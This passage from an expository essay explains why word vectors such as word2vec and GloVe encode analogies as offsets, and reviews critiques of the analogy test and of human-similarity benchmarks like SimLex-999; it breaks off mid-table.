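$M^\star$ gets 66.3% with all cells weighted equally, so unequal weights aren't necessary, though compressing the extreme values may well have the same effect. In the fourth row, setting negative PMI values to 0 barely lowers agreement with human ratings but lowers the analogy score by 17 percentage points. Good nearness therefore doesn't guarantee good offsets in real text, just as it didn't with made-up coordinates.

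### Broad distinctions before fine ones

One can write a symmetric table as a sum of patterns, called eigenvectors, each with a strength, called its eigenvalue. A pattern assigns one number to every word, and it contributes to the cell for words $i$ and $j$ the product of their two numbers times the eigenvalue. The best least-squares approximation using vectors with $d$ dimensions keeps the $d$ strongest patterns and drops the rest, provided that the eigenvalues of the kept patterns are positive.

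Suppose that $M^\star$ is 1 for a word with itself, 0.6 for two animals or two vehicles, and 0.1 for an animal and a vehicle. With four words, the patterns are:

| cat | dog | car | bus | Eigenvalue | Separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | nothing |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.4 | animals from vehicles |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | cat from dog |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | car from bus |

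With only two dimensions, *cat* and *dog* get the same vector and *car* gets a different one. With all four dimensions, *cat* and *dog* get different vectors, but they are still closer together (0.89 apart) than *cat* and *car* (1.34 apart). More generally, if $s$ is the value within a kind and $c$ is the value across kinds, the broad split has strength $1+s-2c$ and the fine splits have strength $1-s$, so the broad split is stronger whenever $s > c$.

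Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, proved a general version of this. They used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, so that *owl* comes under *bird*, which comes under *animal*. Their main assumption is that $M^\star$ is positive, depends only on the number of steps between two words in this hierarchy, and falls as that number grows. For a tree in which every general concept splits into two, they showed that the strongest pattern has the same sign for all words, and that the leading patterns for the splits follow in order from the top of the tree down.

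The first part of the proof shows that the splits in the tree don't interfere with one another. Consider a pattern that is positive on one branch below some concept and negative on the other. For any word outside both branches, each word on the positive side has a counterpart on the negative side at the same distance, so their contributions cancel. The second part explains the order of the splits. The small table that governs a split high in the tree contains the table for a lower split as one of its corners, and the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric table is never smaller than that of such a corner. The higher split's largest eigenvalue is therefore at least as large as the lower split's.

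To check the assumption, Nava and Wyart sampled 5,000 pairs of words at each distance from 0 to 6 steps and found that average co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially with distance. They then sampled up to 5,000 small trees of 15 words under each suitable general word, such as *organism* or *cognition*, and compared the space spanned by the strongest patterns in the theory with the space spanned by those in the vectors. The overlap was consistently larger than after they shuffled the words.

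This is a weaker test of word2vec than it may seem, because the "word2vec" vectors were computed from the eigenvectors of $M^\star$ rather than trained. It shows that real co-occurrence counts are tree-like enough for the theory to apply, but the step from counts to trained vectors relies on the work of Karkada and colleagues. Gemma 2B, a language model from Google, provided a more independent check. Its read-out vectors, which the network uses to score possible next tokens, also matched the theory much better than shuffled vectors did.

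The assumption is also stronger than Harris's hypothesis because it requires *cat* and *dog* to occur near each other, not just in similar environments. Words that often co-occur without being close in WordNet, such as *cow* and *milk*, count as noise in the theory. Individual cells may differ greatly from the average as long as the average falls with WordNet distance, and the broad patterns remain because they average over many cells.

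### One subspace at a time

The same patterns also determine the order in which training learns. Karkada and colleagues solved the training of their simplified model exactly, on the assumption that the vectors start out very small and that training proceeds in tiny steps using the whole text at once. Each pattern then grows independently of the others. The spread of the word vectors along it follows an S-shaped curve, from a tiny starting value $s_0^2$ up to its eigenvalue $\lambda$, in a time of about

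$$\tau=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\lambda}{s_0^2}$$

If we start at $s_0^2=0.001$, the split between animals and vehicles, with eigenvalue 1.4, takes 5.2 units of time to learn. The split between *cat* and *dog*, with eigenvalue 0.4, takes 15. For a while, then, *cat* and *dog* have nearly the same vector, which differs from the vector for *car*. The vectors spread into one new subspace after another until they use all the available dimensions. Stopping training early has the same effect as allowing fewer dimensions from the start.

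The early directions in word2vec's vectors, learned from Wikipedia, are easy to interpret. The words closest to the first are names such as *jones*, *scott* and *gary*, which fits an encyclopedia with many biographies. The second direction relates to government, the third to geography and the eleventh to combat. By the hundredth, the nearest words include *il*, *northern*, *worker* and *oak*, which share no clear theme.

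In ordinary word2vec training, with large starting values and random batches of text, the directions grew in roughly the predicted order and at roughly the predicted times, though they mixed somewhat. The exact solution applies only to the simplified model. The choice of weights matters most, because without it the patterns would not grow separately. Karkada and colleagues argue that word2vec's recommended settings, such as discarding many occurrences of common words, approximate this weighting.

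### Ratios, and the case for offsets

For offsets, the first explanation came with GloVe, a model that Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published in 2014. They suggested looking at ratios of probabilities. *He* is more likely near *king* than near *queen*, and perhaps by the same factor more likely near *man* than near *woman*. *Crown* is common near both *king* and *queen* and uncommon near both *man* and *woman*, so its ratio is close to 1 in both cases. If the two ratios agree for every word $c$ in the vocabulary, the offsets must be equal, because

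$$\log\frac{p(c\mid king)}{p(c\mid queen)}=\mathrm{PMI}(king,c)-\mathrm{PMI}(queen,c)=u_c\cdot(v_{king}-v_{queen})$$

and the same holds for *man* and *woman*. Pennington and colleagues offered this as an intuition. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved it for skip-gram, in both directions, under the assumption that the vectors reproduce the PMI table without error and that the output vectors span the space.

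This raises the question of why the ratios should agree. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) proposes that words have attributes, and that each attribute independently affects which other words appear near a word. The model is essentially Rumelhart and Abrahamson's cube of kinship terms with more dimensions, but used as a hypothesis about text.

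### An example with four words

Let each word have two attributes. Let $r$ be +1 for royal words and −1 for others, and let $g$ be +1 for male words and −1 for female ones. Suppose that two words with attributes $(r,g)$ and $(r',g')$ co-occur more or less often than chance by the factor

$$M=(1+0.6\,rr')(1+0.4\,gg')$$

Two royal words then attract each other by a factor of 1.6, and a royal word and a common one co-occur only 0.4 times as often as chance, before gender comes in. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Because $rr'$ is always +1 or −1, the logarithm of each factor is a constant plus a multiple of $rr'$ or $gg'$:

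$$\log M=-0.31+0.69\,rr'+0.42\,gg'$$

The constant is the same for all pairs and doesn't help to tell words apart, so we can leave it out. Vectors with the coordinates $(\sqrt{0.69}\,r,\ \sqrt{0.42}\,g)$ have exactly the right dot products for the rest. If we factorise $M$ itself, we multiply out the brackets and get

$$M=1+0.6\,rr'+0.4\,gg'+0.24\,rr'gg'$$

which needs four coordinates, including one for the product $rg$:

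| Word | r | g | Vector from log M | Vector from M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | +1 | +1 | (0.83, 0.65) | (1, 0.77, 0.63, 0.49) |
| queen | +1 | −1 | (0.83, −0.65) | (1, 0.77, −0.63, −0.49) |
| man | −1 | +1 | (−0.83, 0.65) | (1, −0.77, 0.63, −0.49) |
| woman | −1 | −1 | (−0.83, −0.65) | (1, −0.77, −0.63, 0.49) |

With the vectors from log M, king − man + woman is (0.83, −0.65), which is exactly the vector for *queen*. With the vectors from M, it is (1, 0.77, −0.63, 1.47). The first three coordinates match *queen*, but the last should be −0.49. The nearest word to that point is *king*, at a distance of 1.60, followed by *woman* at 1.83 and *queen* at 1.96.

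The extra coordinate encodes whether the two attributes have the same sign, which can't be written as a royalty term plus a gender term. It also has the smallest eigenvalue, so if we allow only three dimensions, it drops out and the parallelogram is perfect again.

The target used by Karkada and colleagues, $M^\star$, lies between the two. In this example, its coefficients are 0.63 for $rr'$ and 0.37 for $gg'$. The coefficient for their product is only 0.04, compared with 0.24 in $M$. This fits well with its performance on analogies, which is close to word2vec's.

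### Four observations

Korchinski and colleagues built the model to explain four findings. The first is that the strongest eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table already separate words by meaning. In the model, each attribute has its own eigenvector. Combinations of attributes have weaker eigenvectors, because their strengths are products of numbers below 1.

The second is that analogies improve as the vectors gain dimensions and then level off. An analogy involving royalty and gender can't work until the vectors have a dimension for each. Once every attribute has a dimension, more dimensions add nothing to the factorisation of log M, since the model's table has no other patterns.

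Analogies also work better with log M than with M. The example shows why, but it understates the problem with M. If three attributes have strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the product of the first two has strength 0.72, far more than the third attribute, so no cut-off keeps all the attributes and leaves out all the products. With log M, the parallelograms are exact regardless of the strengths. On Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, log M (with a small constant added to avoid infinities) did better than M, as predicted.

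The fourth and most surprising finding, reported by Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos in 2020, is that analogies survive even if the co-occurrences of the pairs concerned, such as *king* with *queen* and *man* with *woman*, are removed from the text. So a model can learn how *king* and *queen* differ even if the two words never occur together. The attribute model with $d$ attributes has $2^d$ words, each with exactly one partner that differs from it only in gender. With eight attributes, removing all such pairs changes one of the 256 cells in each row. The gender pattern hardly changes, because it is spread over all the other cells, such as those for *king* with *prince* or *queen* with *actress*. Korchinski and colleagues also blanked out the cells for each relation in their Wikipedia table, and accuracy fell very little.

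They also added random noise to the table and, in a model with twelve attributes, deleted 85% of the words, which removes more than 97% of the cells. Analogies still worked. This matters because no language has a word for every combination of attributes. With noise, however, accuracy eventually fell as the vectors gained dimensions, because the later dimensions contained only noise.

Real offsets behave similarly. Karkada and colleagues collected the offsets of about 30 word pairs for each relation. The offsets looked like random vectors that shared one strong direction, which was roughly their average. A few of the leading eigenvectors made up most of that direction. This agrees with Mikolov and colleagues, who found that averaging ten pairs gives a better offset than using one. As the vectors gained dimensions, the shared part first grew relative to the noise and then shrank. Accuracy often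 didn't fall when it shrank, because words are also farther apart in a larger space, so fewer wrong answers lie near *Tokyo*.

The model greatly simplifies language by treating attributes as binary and independent. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that words with several meanings, such as *bank*, don't fit it, and that some attributes are hierarchical. Nava and Wyart's theory covers hierarchical attributes. A related theory covers attributes that vary continuously, such as the time of year, and predicts that the months lie on a circle.

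### Earlier explanations

Several earlier theories differed mostly in their assumptions. Arora and colleagues proposed the first rigorous one in 2016. They modeled a writer's topic as a point that moves slowly over a sphere, and assumed that words are likely when their vectors point towards it. If the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the dot product of two of them corresponds to their PMI, and offsets follow from that.

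Most of the criticism concerns the even spread. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite experiments by Mimno and Thompson, who found in 2017 that skip-gram vectors are not spread evenly. They also cite Gittens and colleagues, who object that the theory presupposes the word vectors it should explain. Korchinski and colleagues add that an even spread would make all the non-zero eigenvalues of the PMI table equal, whereas in real text they vary widely. I think this last objection is the most serious, because if those eigenvalues were equal, no pattern would come before any other, and there would be no order of broad and fine distinctions to explain.

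Ethayarajh and colleagues made no assumption about how the vectors are spread. They started from geometry. In a parallelogram, opposite sides are equally long, and the squared length of a side depends only on dot products. If the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly, one can translate those dot products into co-occurrence statistics, and the length of the side between $x$ and $y$ then depends only on

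$$\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y)=\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)+\log p(x,y)$$

which they call the co-occurrence shifted PMI. An analogy holds exactly if this quantity is the same for every pair in the relation, if it is also the same for the other two sides of the parallelogram, and if the four words lie in a plane. It follows that words are closer together the higher their csPMI is.

The translation also needs strong assumptions, which a revised version of the paper states. The chance of finding a word near itself must be the same for all words, and each word's output vector must be its input vector times a fixed number. Above all, the vectors must reproduce the table without error. Karkada and colleagues point out that in practice they never do, because they have too few dimensions. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that the errors are small for frequent pairs, and that the rule only has to find the nearest word,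 not match its vector exactly.

Their measurements give the theory moderate support. For randomly chosen words, the correlation between squared distance and negative csPMI was 0.50, so csPMI accounts for about a quarter of the variation in distance. Across fourteen types of analogy, accuracy tended to be lower where csPMI varied more within the relation, with a correlation of −0.70. But word frequency could explain much of this pattern. Common countries and their capitals co-occurred a median of about 3,400 times, and the rule solved 95.4% of those analogies. Countries and their currencies co-occurred a median of 19 times, and the rule solved 9.2%. The currency relation also had the most variable csPMI, so it's unclear whether the relation is intrinsically inconsistent or the text just rarely mentions it.

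Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, built their theory on paraphrase. A word paraphrases a pair of words if it predicts the same neighbours as the two words do together. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, gives the decomposition on which this rests:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\{a,b\},c)=\mathrm{PMI}(a,c)+\mathrm{PMI}(b,c)+\Delta_c$$

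The error term $\Delta_c$ compares how strongly $a$ and $b$ are associated near $c$ with how strongly they are associated in general. If it is zero, the PMI row for the pair is the sum of the rows for the two words, and the same holds for vectors that factorise the table. Mikolov and colleagues left this condition out of their explanation of sums such as *Russian* plus *river*. On this account, an analogy holds when *king* and *woman* together predict the same neighbours as *queen* and *man* together, apart from such errors.

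Allen and Hospedales's explanation doesn't require exact reconstruction or evenly spread vectors, but it introduces error terms that may be large. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that Allen and Hospedales gave no systematic evidence that these errors are small in practice. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) rejects the explanation altogether in its title. It is also odd to base an analogy on how often *king* and *woman* occur together with a third word, since a text may contain very few such cases.

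Ri and Lee (2023) argued in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* that a contrastive objective is enough to produce parallel offsets. Their simple method, which pulls some pairs of words together and pushes others apart, produced these offsets and trained about 50 times faster than popular word-vector methods, with competitive scores. This result is compatible with the attribute model, which explains why text contains the regularities that such an objective picks up.

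### Pairs of words and shallow models

All these theories start from a table of word pairs. The table records which words appear within a window of each other but not their order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contribute the same pairs. It also has a single row for all senses of *bank*, and Nava and Wyart tested only words without competing senses. The models are also shallow. Skip-gram scores a pair with one dot product, which makes it possible to predict which patterns it will learn.

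Language models predict the next token from all the preceding text, using many non-linear layers. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to this task and finds that concepts again correspond to principal components of the training statistics. But it draws on exact formulas for training that hold for two-layer linear networks with a squared-error objective, and language models usually train with cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the correct token. Nava and Wyart also regard the training of transformers as an open problem for their theory. Their theory's match with Gemma concerns read-out vectors, which are the same for a given token in every context, so it doesn't show how the network arranges the contextual encodings in its middle layers.

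## How well does the analogy result hold up?

An answer on the analogy test can be correct for two reasons. The offset from A to B may match the offset from C to the right answer, D, or D may lie so close to C that the rule finds it whatever the offset is. The 65.6% accuracy that Mikolov and colleagues reported for their best skip-gram model doesn't separate these cases, and most of the later criticism is an attempt to do so.

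### Allowing the question words as answers

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the test of Mikolov and colleagues on skip-gram vectors from Wikipedia and a large web corpus, without the usual rule that A, B and C can't be answers. The word nearest to B − A + C was C itself in 93% of cases and B in another 5%, leaving at most 2% for the right answer. Linzen grants that a sensible person wouldn't answer with a word from the question either. But the exclusion still accounts for part of the usual score, which makes that score weaker evidence about the geometry.

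With the exclusion back in place, the rule got 60% right. Linzen compared this with two simpler rules. One ignores both A and B and returns the word nearest to C. The other ignores only A and returns the word nearest to B + C. The results depended on how many words on either side counted as context when the vectors were trained:

| Context window | Parallelogram rule | Nearest to C | Nearest to B + C |
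|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53% | 11% | 12% |
| 5 words | 60% | 24% | 31% |
| 10 words | 58% | 25% | 32% |

The full rule always scored highest, so the offset contributes something. But with the wider windows, a rule that never uses A, and so has no offset, got more than half of the full rule's score. The narrowest window had the lowest score and gained the most from the offset. Choosing vectors by their analogy score would therefore mean rejecting the set with the best evidence of constant offsets.

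The averages also hide large differences between relations. For plurals, the word nearest to C was right 70% of the time. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) reports that using the full rule for plurals added only about 10 percentage points.

Some made-up coordinates show how the rule can succeed without a parallelogram. Let *apple* be at (1, 5), *apples* at (1.2, 5), *car* at (5, 1), *cars* at (5, 1.3) and *truck* at (6, 2). The step from *apple* to *apples* goes right and the step from *car* to *cars* goes up, so the two offsets are perpendicular. The rule leads to apples − apple + car = (5.2, 1):

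| Word | Distance from (5.2, 1) | Angle from (5.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| car | 0.20 | 0.4° |
| cars | 0.36 | 3.7° |
| truck | 1.28 | 7.5° |

*Car* comes first, and once we exclude it, the answer is *cars*. We would still get *cars* if we subtracted the offset instead of adding it, which would take us to (4.8, 1). Linzen did this with real vectors and still got 45% of the plurals right.

Rogers and colleagues concluded that real offsets typically have very little effect on C. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, agree that the test is flawed but reject this explanation. They found that the offsets in Google's skip-gram vectors are about as long as the word vectors themselves. The trouble is their direction. Write $o$ for the offset B − A and $p$ for the offset D − C. Apart from a scaling factor, the score of the right answer is then

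$$(C+o)\cdot D = C\cdot D + o\cdot p + o\cdot C$$

The first term measures how similar C and D are, and the second measures how well the two offsets match. The last term doesn't depend on D. In the Google vectors, the first term was the largest on average. The second was positive for every relation but almost always smaller than the first.

The same algebra explains why C usually wins. If all the word vectors have length 1, D scores higher than C only when $o\cdot p > 1 - C\cdot D$. The right-hand side is half the squared length of $p$, so if the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must exceed 0.5. Fournier and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.30 for grammatical endings and 0.20 or less for other kinds of relation.

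A long offset can also lead to the right answer by accident. Suppose C and D have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, so the distance between them is also 1. Now add to C an offset of length 1 that is perpendicular to both. The resulting point has a cosine of 0.71 with C, 0.35 with D and 0 with a word unrelated to C, D or the offset. If we exclude C, D is by far the closest word, although the offset didn't point towards it.

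### Reversed analogies

"Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to what?" uses the same offset as "Greece is to Athens as Iraq is to what?", with the opposite sign. If the test measured only offsets, accuracy should be the same in both directions. Linzen found that reversing the questions lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, and from 90% to 53% for common capitals. The original test goes from capital to country, so the famous direction, from France to Paris, is the harder one.

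When the analogies were reversed, the change in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the change for the rule that returns the word nearest to C. Much of the difference between the two directions therefore comes from how crowded the words' neighbourhoods are. For example, if most of the words near Greece are other countries, any of them could be returned instead of Athens.

Accuracy fell furthest for American cities and their states, from 69% to 17%. Linzen attributes this to the many cities in each state. A constant offset is impossible here, because if the same offset led from *Houston* to *Texas* and from *Dallas* to *Texas*, *Houston* and *Dallas* would have to be the same vector. In the reverse direction, the test also accepts only one city, even though each state has several.

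### Endings, capitals and parts of wholes

The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka published in 2016, covers a much wider range of relations than the original test. It has forty, with fifty word pairs each, divided equally among four groups. Fournier and colleagues report these scores for Google's skip-gram vectors:

| Group | Examples | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
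|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student → students, follow → followed | 69% | 10% |
| Derivation | bake → baker, able → unable | 16% | 0.5% |
| Encyclopedic | Athens → Greece, dog → bark | 20% | 20% |
| Lexicographic | car → engine, sofa → couch, up → down | 6% | 0.6% |

Rogers and colleagues found the same kind of gap with GloVe vectors, which scored 59% on inflection, 26% on encyclopedic relations and 8% on derivation. Linzen's scores for capitals are much higher than this encyclopedic average, so the average covers relations with widely different scores.

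The encyclopedic score doesn't fall when the question words are allowed as answers. Rogers and colleagues explain that a question word can be the right answer in this group. For example, the answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is *white*. The usual rule excludes that answer, so it creates some errors as well as hiding others.

The relation of part to whole belongs to the lexicographic group, where offsets solve almost no analogies. Part of the reason is that a whole has many parts. A car has an engine, doors and wheels, but adding one offset to *car* reaches only one point. Synonymy and opposition run equally in both directions, so a constant offset would have to work both ways. If *couch* is *sofa* plus some offset, and *sofa* is *couch* plus the same offset, then the offset is zero and the two words have the same vector.

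The distance between C and the right answer accounts for much of the remaining variation in accuracy. Rogers and colleagues sorted the BATS questions by the cosine between the two and found that accuracy was lower when they were farther apart. This fits the contrast between inflection and derivation, since *follow* and *followed* occur in much the same contexts, while *happy* and *happiness* play different roles in a sentence.

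Their examples for the prefix *re-* show how irregular the offsets can be even where the meaning is regular. They used ten different pairs to look for the counterpart of *marry*. *Apply* and *reapply* correctly gave *remarry*, but *acquire* and *reacquire* gave *fiancée*, *tell* and *retell* gave *betrothed*, and *engage* and *reengage* gave *eloped*. The other six gave *marries* or *marrying*. The distance between *marry* and *remarry* was the same every time, so it can't explain why one pair worked and nine failed.

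Rogers and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect word vectors to do better on analogies. Each word takes part in hundreds of relations, and its partners in those relations can't all be its nearest neighbours. Many questions also have several defensible answers. For example, "trout is to river as lion is to what?" could be answered with den, savanna or zoo. But they also cite work by Drozd and colleagues in which a classifier recovered relations that the parallelogram rule had missed, so vectors that score low on a relation can still contain it in another form.

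### Offset concentration and pairing consistency

Fournier and colleagues wanted to measure offsets without interference from the words around them. Their first measure, offset concentration, is the average cosine between the offsets of all the word pairs in a relation. It is 1 if all the offsets are parallel and about 0 if they point in random directions.

Offset concentration can be high simply because all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another. Every step from a country to a capital then goes roughly the same way, including the step from France to Beijing. The made-up coordinates from earlier are an extreme case, with France at (0, 0), Germany at (0, 1), Paris at (10, 1) and Berlin at (10, 0). The true offsets are (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. But if we pair France with Berlin and Germany with Paris, both offsets are (10, 0), so the offsets of the wrong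 pairs are more parallel than those of the right ones.

The second measure, pairing consistency, tests for this. It shuffles the capitals so that no country keeps its own. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between two true offsets is higher than one between two shuffled offsets, averaged over fifty shuffles. A score of 0.5 means that the right pairs are no more parallel than the wrong ones, and a score of 1 means that they are always more parallel. In the example with France and Germany, the score would be 0.

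For Google's skip-gram vectors, the results were:

| Group | Offset concentration | The same after shuffling | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Fournier and colleagues also built nonsense relations, such as random pairs of singular nouns and past-tense verbs. These often had a higher offset concentration than real relations, but their pairing consistency stayed at 0.5. All four groups of real relations scored above 0.5 on pairing consistency, so the researchers conclude that the vectors encode some regularities, even though the standard test measures them badly.

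The regularity is strong for inflection but weak for encyclopedic relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals. For encyclopedic relations, the cosine between the offsets of two true pairs exceeds that of two shuffled pairs only 56% of the time, and shuffling barely lowers the concentration of the offsets. Most of the apparent constant offset in this group is the distance between two classes of words. These results are averaged over ten relations, and the regularity may be much stronger in some of them.

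The new measure also changes which vectors look best. Numberbatch, a set of word vectors built from text and a database of general knowledge, scored only 36% on the inflection questions in the standard test, compared with 69% for Google's skip-gram. But its pairing consistency for inflection was 0.924, the highest of the six sets that Fournier and colleagues compared.

### A direction without parallel offsets

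A relation can also have a direction in the space even when its offsets are far from parallel. For example, if two source words are at (0, 0) and (0, 1) and their targets are at (1, 5) and (1, −4), the offsets are (1, 5) and (1, −5), which point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.92. Yet the vertical line x = 0.5 separates the source words from the targets, and the horizontal direction leads from one class to the other.

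*Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea on BATS with 19 published sets of vectors. The average cosine between offsets was 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the set, so the offsets were much closer to perpendicular than to parallel. Fournier and colleagues, who kept only one answer for each word, found higher averages. For each relation, Kennedy and colleagues fitted the plane that separates source words from target words with the widest possible margin, then moved from a new source word at right angles to the plane.

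The researchers left out one source word at a time and predicted its target, allowing every word in the vocabulary as an answer. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines how many right answers a method finds with how highly it ranks them. A perfect score is 1. With Google's skip-gram vectors, searching around the source word without an offset scored 0.20, adding the average offset scored 0.35, and stepping away from the plane scored 0.51. The plane method gave the best results in all 19 sets.

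Testing on new words is essential because, in 300 dimensions, a plane can separate almost any fifty points from almost any other fifty. Success on new words is better evidence than separability alone, but only of a direction from one class to another, such as from countries to capitals. The plane doesn't distinguish Paris from Beijing, so the method still depends on Paris being near France to find the right capital.

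The score of the average offset also shows that weakly aligned offsets can be useful. Fournier and colleagues derive the average cosine between $N$ offsets and their common direction from the offset concentration $c$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}+\frac{N-1}{N}\,c}$$

For fifty pairs with a concentration of 0.295, this gives 0.56, compared with 0.14 for fifty random offsets. Fifty offsets together define a direction quite well, even though any two may have little in common. This agrees with Karkada and colleagues' finding that offsets resemble random vectors that share one strong direction.

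### Human judgements of relations

Psychologists have tested whether parallelograms describe how people judge relations, rather than whether they give the answers chosen by a test's creators. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) had people rate how similar the relations in two word pairs were, on a scale from 1 to 7, for about 6,200 such comparisons. They checked these ratings against the cosine between the two pairs' offsets in word2vec and GloVe vectors. The two measures matched best for relations such as *soldier* to *gun*. They did not match at all for synonyms or for contrasts such as *old* to *young*, as one would expect of relations that run in both directions.

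Chen and colleagues also found a problem that better word vectors can't fix. The cosine between two offsets is the same whichever comes first, but people's judgements depend on the order. When people saw *angry* and *smile* before *exhausted* and *run*, they rated the similarity of the relations 4.76 on average, compared with 2.36 in the opposite order. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first pair determines which relation people look for. People who see *angry* and *smile* first may think of anger taking away the wish to smile, and exhaustion likewise takes away the wish to run. Those who see *exhausted* and *run* first may think of running as a cause of exhaustion, but smiling doesn't cause anger. Order had a significant effect in 77 of 500 comparisons, where 25 would be expected by chance.

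Distances must also satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. So if two relations are each close to a third, they can't be very far from each other. Chen and colleagues wrote twelve triples of word pairs that they expected to break this rule. One was *nurse* and *patient*, *mother* and *baby*, and *frog* and *tadpole*. A mother cares for her baby as a nurse cares for a patient, and a baby grows up as a tadpole does, but the relation of nurse to patient has little in common with that of frog to tadpole. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's ratings of the analogies averaged 5.44 for the first and second pairs, 5.43 for the second and third, and only 2.99 for the first and third. The cosines from word2vec and GloVe showed no significant difference of this kind.

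Chen and colleagues chose the triples to expose problems, and in most of the 500 comparisons they detected no effect of order. Even so, both results are evidence against the idea that a single offset captures how two words are related. *Mother* and *baby* are related in at least two ways, and which one matters depends on the comparison. Static vectors cannot reflect this, but vectors that change with context could in principle.

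In *Parallelograms revisited*, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) asked people to complete more than 800 analogies and collected about thirty answers to each. For each analogy, they ranked the whole vocabulary by closeness to B − A + C and again by closeness to C alone, then compared where people's answers came in the two rankings. When an answer's position differed, ranking by closeness to C alone placed it higher in 54% of cases with word2vec and 57% with GloVe.

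The margin is small, but it's remarkable that a rule using no relation between words outperforms the parallelogram at all. For the most common answer to each question, the parallelogram did slightly better, though not significantly. Peterson and colleagues also note that people in a hurry may just write a word similar to C. In that case, the experiment would measure effort more than how people understand analogies.

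### Ratings of answers from people and language models

Liu and colleagues followed up this last possibility. They gave 846 of the same problems to six large language models and collected 40 answers per problem from each. They then had 390 people rate how well answers from people and models preserved the relation, but only for the 588 problems from one of the three original collections.

Raters scored answers from five of the six models higher than the human answers, by 0.08 to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", models suggested *shock*, which scored 6.38, while the best human answer, *chaos*, scored 5.62. The models' advantage was larger on problems where their answers fitted the parallelogram in GloVe vectors better than the human answers did. It was no larger, and if anything smaller, where the models' answers were closer to C.

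When Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers to each problem, no model did significantly better than people, and two did slightly worse. The models' overall advantage had come from the many weaker answers that some people gave. Even among the most frequent answers, a better fit to the parallelogram predicted a higher rating.

The study therefore supports the parallelogram as a description of what makes an analogy good, although the link is weak. The correlation between an answer's rating and its closeness to B − A + C was only 0.16, and it rose to 0.24 after Liu and colleagues adjusted the GloVe vectors to form better parallelograms. Closeness to C still gave the answers that people and models produce a better average rank than the parallelogram did. Liu and colleagues point out that this average depends heavily on a few answers that rank very low under both rules. The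 parallelogram did better near the top of the list.

None of this shows that language models solve analogies with parallelograms. GloVe is a separate set of static vectors, and the models' answers can fit its geometry however they were produced. Liu and colleagues also extracted word vectors from inside the four models with public weights. The fit to a parallelogram in those vectors predicted human ratings much less well, with standardised regression coefficients of 0.03 to 0.09 for words presented alone, compared with 0.19 for GloVe. The prediction was weaker still for words presented inside the analogy. But predicting human ratings is an indirect test of a network's geometry. A relation could have a clear direction inside a model and still have little effect on the cosine between two whole offsets, if those offsets also contain a lot of information unrelated to it.

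## Do distances between word vectors match human judgements of similarity?

Analogies test the offsets between word vectors. To test whether words with similar meanings lie close together, researchers ask people to rate pairs of words and check whether a model ranks the pairs in the same order. The result depends heavily on what raters are told to judge. In one widely used set of ratings, for example, *dog* and *cat* score only 1.75 out of 10.

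### Two sets of ratings

For years the most popular test was WordSim-353. Gabrilovich (2002), in *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection*, reports that thirteen people rated 153 of its word pairs and sixteen people rated the other 200, from 0 for unrelated words to 10 for closely related or identical ones. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, object that the instructions mixed up similarity and relatedness and told people to count opposites as similar. *Coffee* and *cup* received a higher rating than *car* and *train*.

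Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999 to measure similarity separately from relatedness. They took 900 pairs from an experiment in which people had written down the first related word that came to mind, and made 99 more by pairing words at random. Five hundred US residents then rated the pairs, with about fifty people rating each one. The instructions gave *cup* and *mug* as an example of synonyms, *alligator* and *crocodile* as very similar, and *car* and *tyre* as related but not similar. Raters who were unsure were told to consider how close the two words were to being synonyms.

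People could follow this distinction. When Hill and colleagues had a hundred other people rate the WordSim pairs under the new instructions, the average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. The old and new ratings correlated at 0.73 for the pairs an earlier team had classified as similar, but only 0.38 for those it had classified as merely related.

### Scoring a model

A model's score is usually Spearman's rank correlation. One ranks the pairs by their human ratings and again by the cosines of their vectors. If $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks and there are $n$ pairs without ties, the score is

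$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The ratings below come from a copy of SimLex-999 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, except the rating for *dirty* and *narrow*, which Hill and colleagues give. The cosines are invented.

| Pair | Rating | Rank | Cosine | Rank | d² |
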